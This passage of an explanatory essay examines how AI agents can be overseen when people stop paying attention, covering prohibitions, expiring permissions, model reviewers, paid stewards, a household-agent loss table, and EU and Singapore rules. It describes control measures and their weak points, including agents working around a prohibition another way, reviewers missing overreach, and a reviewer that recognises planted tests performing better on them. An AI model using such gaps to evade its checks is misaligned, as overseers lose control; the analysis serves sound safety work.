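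An absolute prohibition takes an ability away from the agent. IMDA prefers blocking a tool to telling the agent not to use it. Dayos, a business software company, doesn't let its agent handle the riskiest 10% of IT requests, such as security changes. A prohibition also blocks the action in the rare cases where it would have been right, and it fails if the agent can get the same result another way, such as with a Python program that deletes files. Someone other than the user will usually have to set the prohibition, since the people in Yan's experiment rarely chose "never".

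Permissions that expire also protect the owner without any action, but expiry can stop a useful service. At the budgeting-app firm that FDATA described, most of the people whose bank-data consent lapsed later came back. Expiry protects best when the most dangerous permissions expire soonest, but products don't always follow that order. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files ends with the session, while approval for a shell command can last for the whole project, though CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

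### Moving the attention elsewhere

A model reviewer checks every risky action however long the owner has been away. It uses computing power and sometimes blocks good actions. In Anthropic's March figures, it missed 17% of real overreach. It can judge a request only against what the owner has said, so it may keep approving something the owner wanted last year.

Vendors can monitor many accounts at once and pause an agent that behaves strangely. This could reveal a new kind of fraud before any owner noticed it, but the vendor has to inspect people's private activity. The vendor would also struggle to spot harm that looks normal, such as a weekly grocery order for someone who has moved out. It also sees only its own side of a transaction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that agents from different organisations can interact in ways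 that no single organisation's controls can cover.

An owner could also pay a person to check the agent. Dayos does something similar in its own IT department, where an agent resolves 60% of requests without an engineer, all of them low-risk and reversible, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. If the reviewer looked at 5% of actions, they would have a 5% chance of seeing a mistake that happened once and about a 51% chance of seeing one that happened daily for two weeks. Sampling therefore suits mistakes that repeat and can be undone.

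If a steward charged $30 an hour and spent ten minutes a month on each household's agent, the service would cost a household $5 a month, and one full-time steward could look after about 960 households. The steward might get tired or careless, and would have to see the owner's purchases and perhaps their email. Stewards may also have interests of their own. Most of Allra's savers, for example, had ended up in its poor funds through an adviser they were paying.

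### A household agent whose owner never returns

The household agent introduced earlier can read email, edit a calendar and spend up to $50 on a purchase without asking. Suppose that just after the owner's last visit, the agent misreads an old message and starts making one unwanted $45 purchase a day. The bank pays the card bill automatically, and the owner never notices.

| Design | Unwanted spending in the first year | Cost when the agent works properly |
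|---|---|---|
| Original settings | $16,425 | None |
| Log, summary or 24-hour undo period | $16,425 | Reading time or a day's delay |
| Prompts approved without reading | $16,425 | A click for each purchase |
| Prompts never answered | $0 | No purchases |
| Permission that lapses after 90 days | $4,050 | Purchases stop after 90 days |
| Model reviewer that misses 17% | About $2,800 on average | Some good purchases blocked |
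| Steward who checks monthly | Up to $1,395 | A fee and less privacy |
| Bank cap of $100 a month | $1,080 | Larger purchases fail |
| Prepaid card with $200 and no top-up | $180 | Purchases stop when the money runs out |

The reviewer's average is misleading. The 17% comes from coding, and a model given the same mistake every day will probably make the same decision each time. In that case, about five owners in six would lose nothing, and the sixth would lose the full $16,425. The steward's figure assumes that the first visit catches the problem. The monthly cap lets the loss continue at $1,080 a year, while the prepaid card limits the total loss to $200.

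Email is harder to protect, because no cap limits the harm from a leaked medical letter. An agent that shops online can leak the letter to websites even if it isn't allowed to send email. An owner who won't revisit the settings should therefore limit what the agent can read. They could give it a separate mailbox and set up a rule that forwards only bills and delivery notices to it.

The rest of the setup could be similarly narrow. The agent could add calendar entries but not delete or move existing ones. The prepaid card would work only at a few named shops, and all of the agent's access would end after a year. The electricity company would collect payments by direct debit rather than through the agent, so an empty card or expired access could not cut off the power.

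With this setup, the owner could still lose up to $200, the contents of the bills mailbox could still leak, and a false calendar entry could send someone to an appointment that doesn't exist. The agent would also be much less useful, because it couldn't answer the school or rebook a dentist, which may be what the owner wanted it for. Someone who expects to check every week could reasonably allow more, but the review rates suggest that many people who expect to check won't.

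### Should people keep watching?

Mitchell and colleagues think developers and employers should do much more to keep people attentive. A product could ask people to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so people can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Planted errors, like the fake bombs used to test airport screeners, would show when an overseer needed a rest or more training.

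They worry about how approvals affect training, as well as about the mistakes that tired people miss. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains its agents, a tired overseer's clicks could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to oversee. They present this as a possible feedback loop and haven't measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions, often as part of a long plan. They are replying to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They also acknowledge problems with their own proposals, since people may dislike products that make them think harder, and an employer could judge staff performance using records of how carefully they review an agent.

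Others would save human attention for the few decisions where it matters most. Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that oversight should depend on how critical a task is, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email would need stricter control than drafting one. They also borrow the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can handle, to ask how many agents an expert can oversee before fatigue causes too many errors. IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

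There is some support for this in how people use Claude Code, since they reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with the other side that expert attention is scarce and should be reserved for decisions that need human judgement. The two sides differ mainly over what happens between those decisions. If a model handles everything routine, the overseer may lose the skill and context needed for the rare serious case, as Bainbridge's work on automation would predict. If the overseer stays involved in routine work, approval fatigue may ruin their judgement before a serious case arrives. A study could settle much of this by following two groups for months, one seeing three requests a month and the other thirty a day, and planting the same dangerous requests in both.

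The case for sustaining users' attention seems much stronger at work than at home. A programmer needs practice to recognise a bad change to a database, and an employer can provide time and training. People who use an agent at home don't need training to know whether they wanted a $900 sofa, and nobody can schedule them to check. For them, it makes more sense to automate routine checks and ask only about large or irreversible actions. Hard limits should still come first, because a user who has stopped looking will miss important requests too.

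### Who watches the automatic reviewer

If a model oversees an agent in the owner's place, someone still has to check how well the model does it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI within their own companies, including for safety evaluations, and that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify that oversight. The document, which had more than 100 contributors, calls for research on how to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI.

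Monitoring one reviewer model is easier than getting millions of owners to monitor their agents. A small professional team can test the reviewer for everyone who relies on it, without the risk that planted tests will annoy owners into switching them off. The team would need roughly 5,400 realistic cases to measure a miss rate of about 17% to within one percentage point, while Anthropic's March estimate used 52.

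The tests could still mislead. Bengio and colleagues list evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, among the problems that need more research. A reviewer that recognised planted cases might do better on them than on real ones. Invented cases also omit whatever their writers didn't think of, so the team should also check a random sample of the real actions the reviewer approved.

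The vendor has a conflict of interest if it runs these tests alone, because a stricter reviewer interrupts customers more often. Outside auditors would help if they can choose their own cases and publish the results. They would have to repeat the tests after each major update, since an old miss rate is weak evidence of how a new reviewer performs. None of this depends on the owner, so it passes the zero-attention test. However, a flaw that the auditors miss could affect every customer at once.

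### What the law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The European Commission doesn't treat agents as a separate category, so the same rules apply to any agent that meets the definition of high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

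The organisation that uses the system, which the law calls the deployer, also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

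These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

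Most of what Article 14 requires would not work by itself if nobody were watching. A stop button does not help if the overseer never sees a reason to press it, and the article does not set a minimum share of problems that overseers must catch. The duty to assign a trained person helps more, because it makes monitoring the system part of someone's job. Article 14 also allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, which may leave room for limits that work without anyone watching.

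Singapore's framework is guidance, so it has no date on which duties begin. The current version dates from May 2026, with an update in June. In it, IMDA asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and to keep the requests short and clear about the risk. The framework is more specific than Article 14 about checking whether overseers are effective. IMDA recommends auditing their approvals, tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions, and measuring how quickly they respond.

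These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but the approvals may also be correct, as with drug alerts. A fast answer may come from an expert or from someone who didn't read the request. Planted requests would distinguish these cases better.

Neither set of rules does much for households. Article 3 of the AI Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities from its definition of a deployer, so the owner of a household agent has no legal duty to oversee it. An agent that buys groceries and manages a calendar probably isn't high-risk, so its vendor probably wouldn't have to meet Article 14. IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, and most households have no one to audit their approvals.
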